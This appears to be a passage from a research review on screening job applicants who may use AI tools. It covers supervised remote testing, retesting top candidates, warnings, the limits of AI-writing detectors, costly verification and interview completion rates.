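Supervising tests over a webcam keeps much of the convenience of remote testing. Campion, Campion and Strah compared 902 candidates assessed remotely under supervision with 891 assessed on site by the same organisation. Scores on ability tests and case exercises did not differ, but structured interview scores were higher remotely, and the overall pass rate was 5% higher. Candidates considered both settings equally fair. The study had no performance data, so it could not test whether remote and on-site scores predict job performance equally well.

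A cheaper option is to retest only the leading candidates under supervision. In the example where 30% of applicants use AI, suppose the firm retests the top 200 of 1,000 and hires the best 100. If the retest measures ability as well as the original test did among honest applicants, the gain recovers from 0.28 to about 0.46. It remains below 0.54 because some honest applicants never reached the retest.

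Warnings take little effort, and every one tested in Robie and colleagues' study reduced reported AI use, with limited evidence that stating the consequences worked best. This study also relied on applicants' own reports. In the University of Georgia study, explaining how the AI would evaluate interviews also reduced exaggeration. Software that detects AI writing is a poor basis for rejecting applicants, since Cui and colleagues describe current detectors as unreliable.

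Employers can also pay for evidence that is harder to produce. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, evaluators' demand for costly checks, such as background investigations, rose by 6% to 9% when writers had used ChatGPT. *Better job application systems* (2025) proposes scoring hard-to-fake behaviour in recorded interviews, and describes a prototype that estimates mental ability this way. Scoring such behaviour may bring back the group score gaps that HireVue tried to limit by leaving out voice and facial features.

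Avery and colleagues found that reminders had no effect on drop-out, but asking for audio instead of video raised completion by 6 percentage points. The software they tested scores only transcripts, so it doesn't need the video. Inviting fewer people might help more. Participants in the invitation study rated their likelihood of finishing at 8.5 out of 10 when told that 3% of applicants had been invited, and at 6.5 when told that 75% had. But an employer that invites only 3% has to choose them some other way first, usually from their résumés, and can't score everyone.
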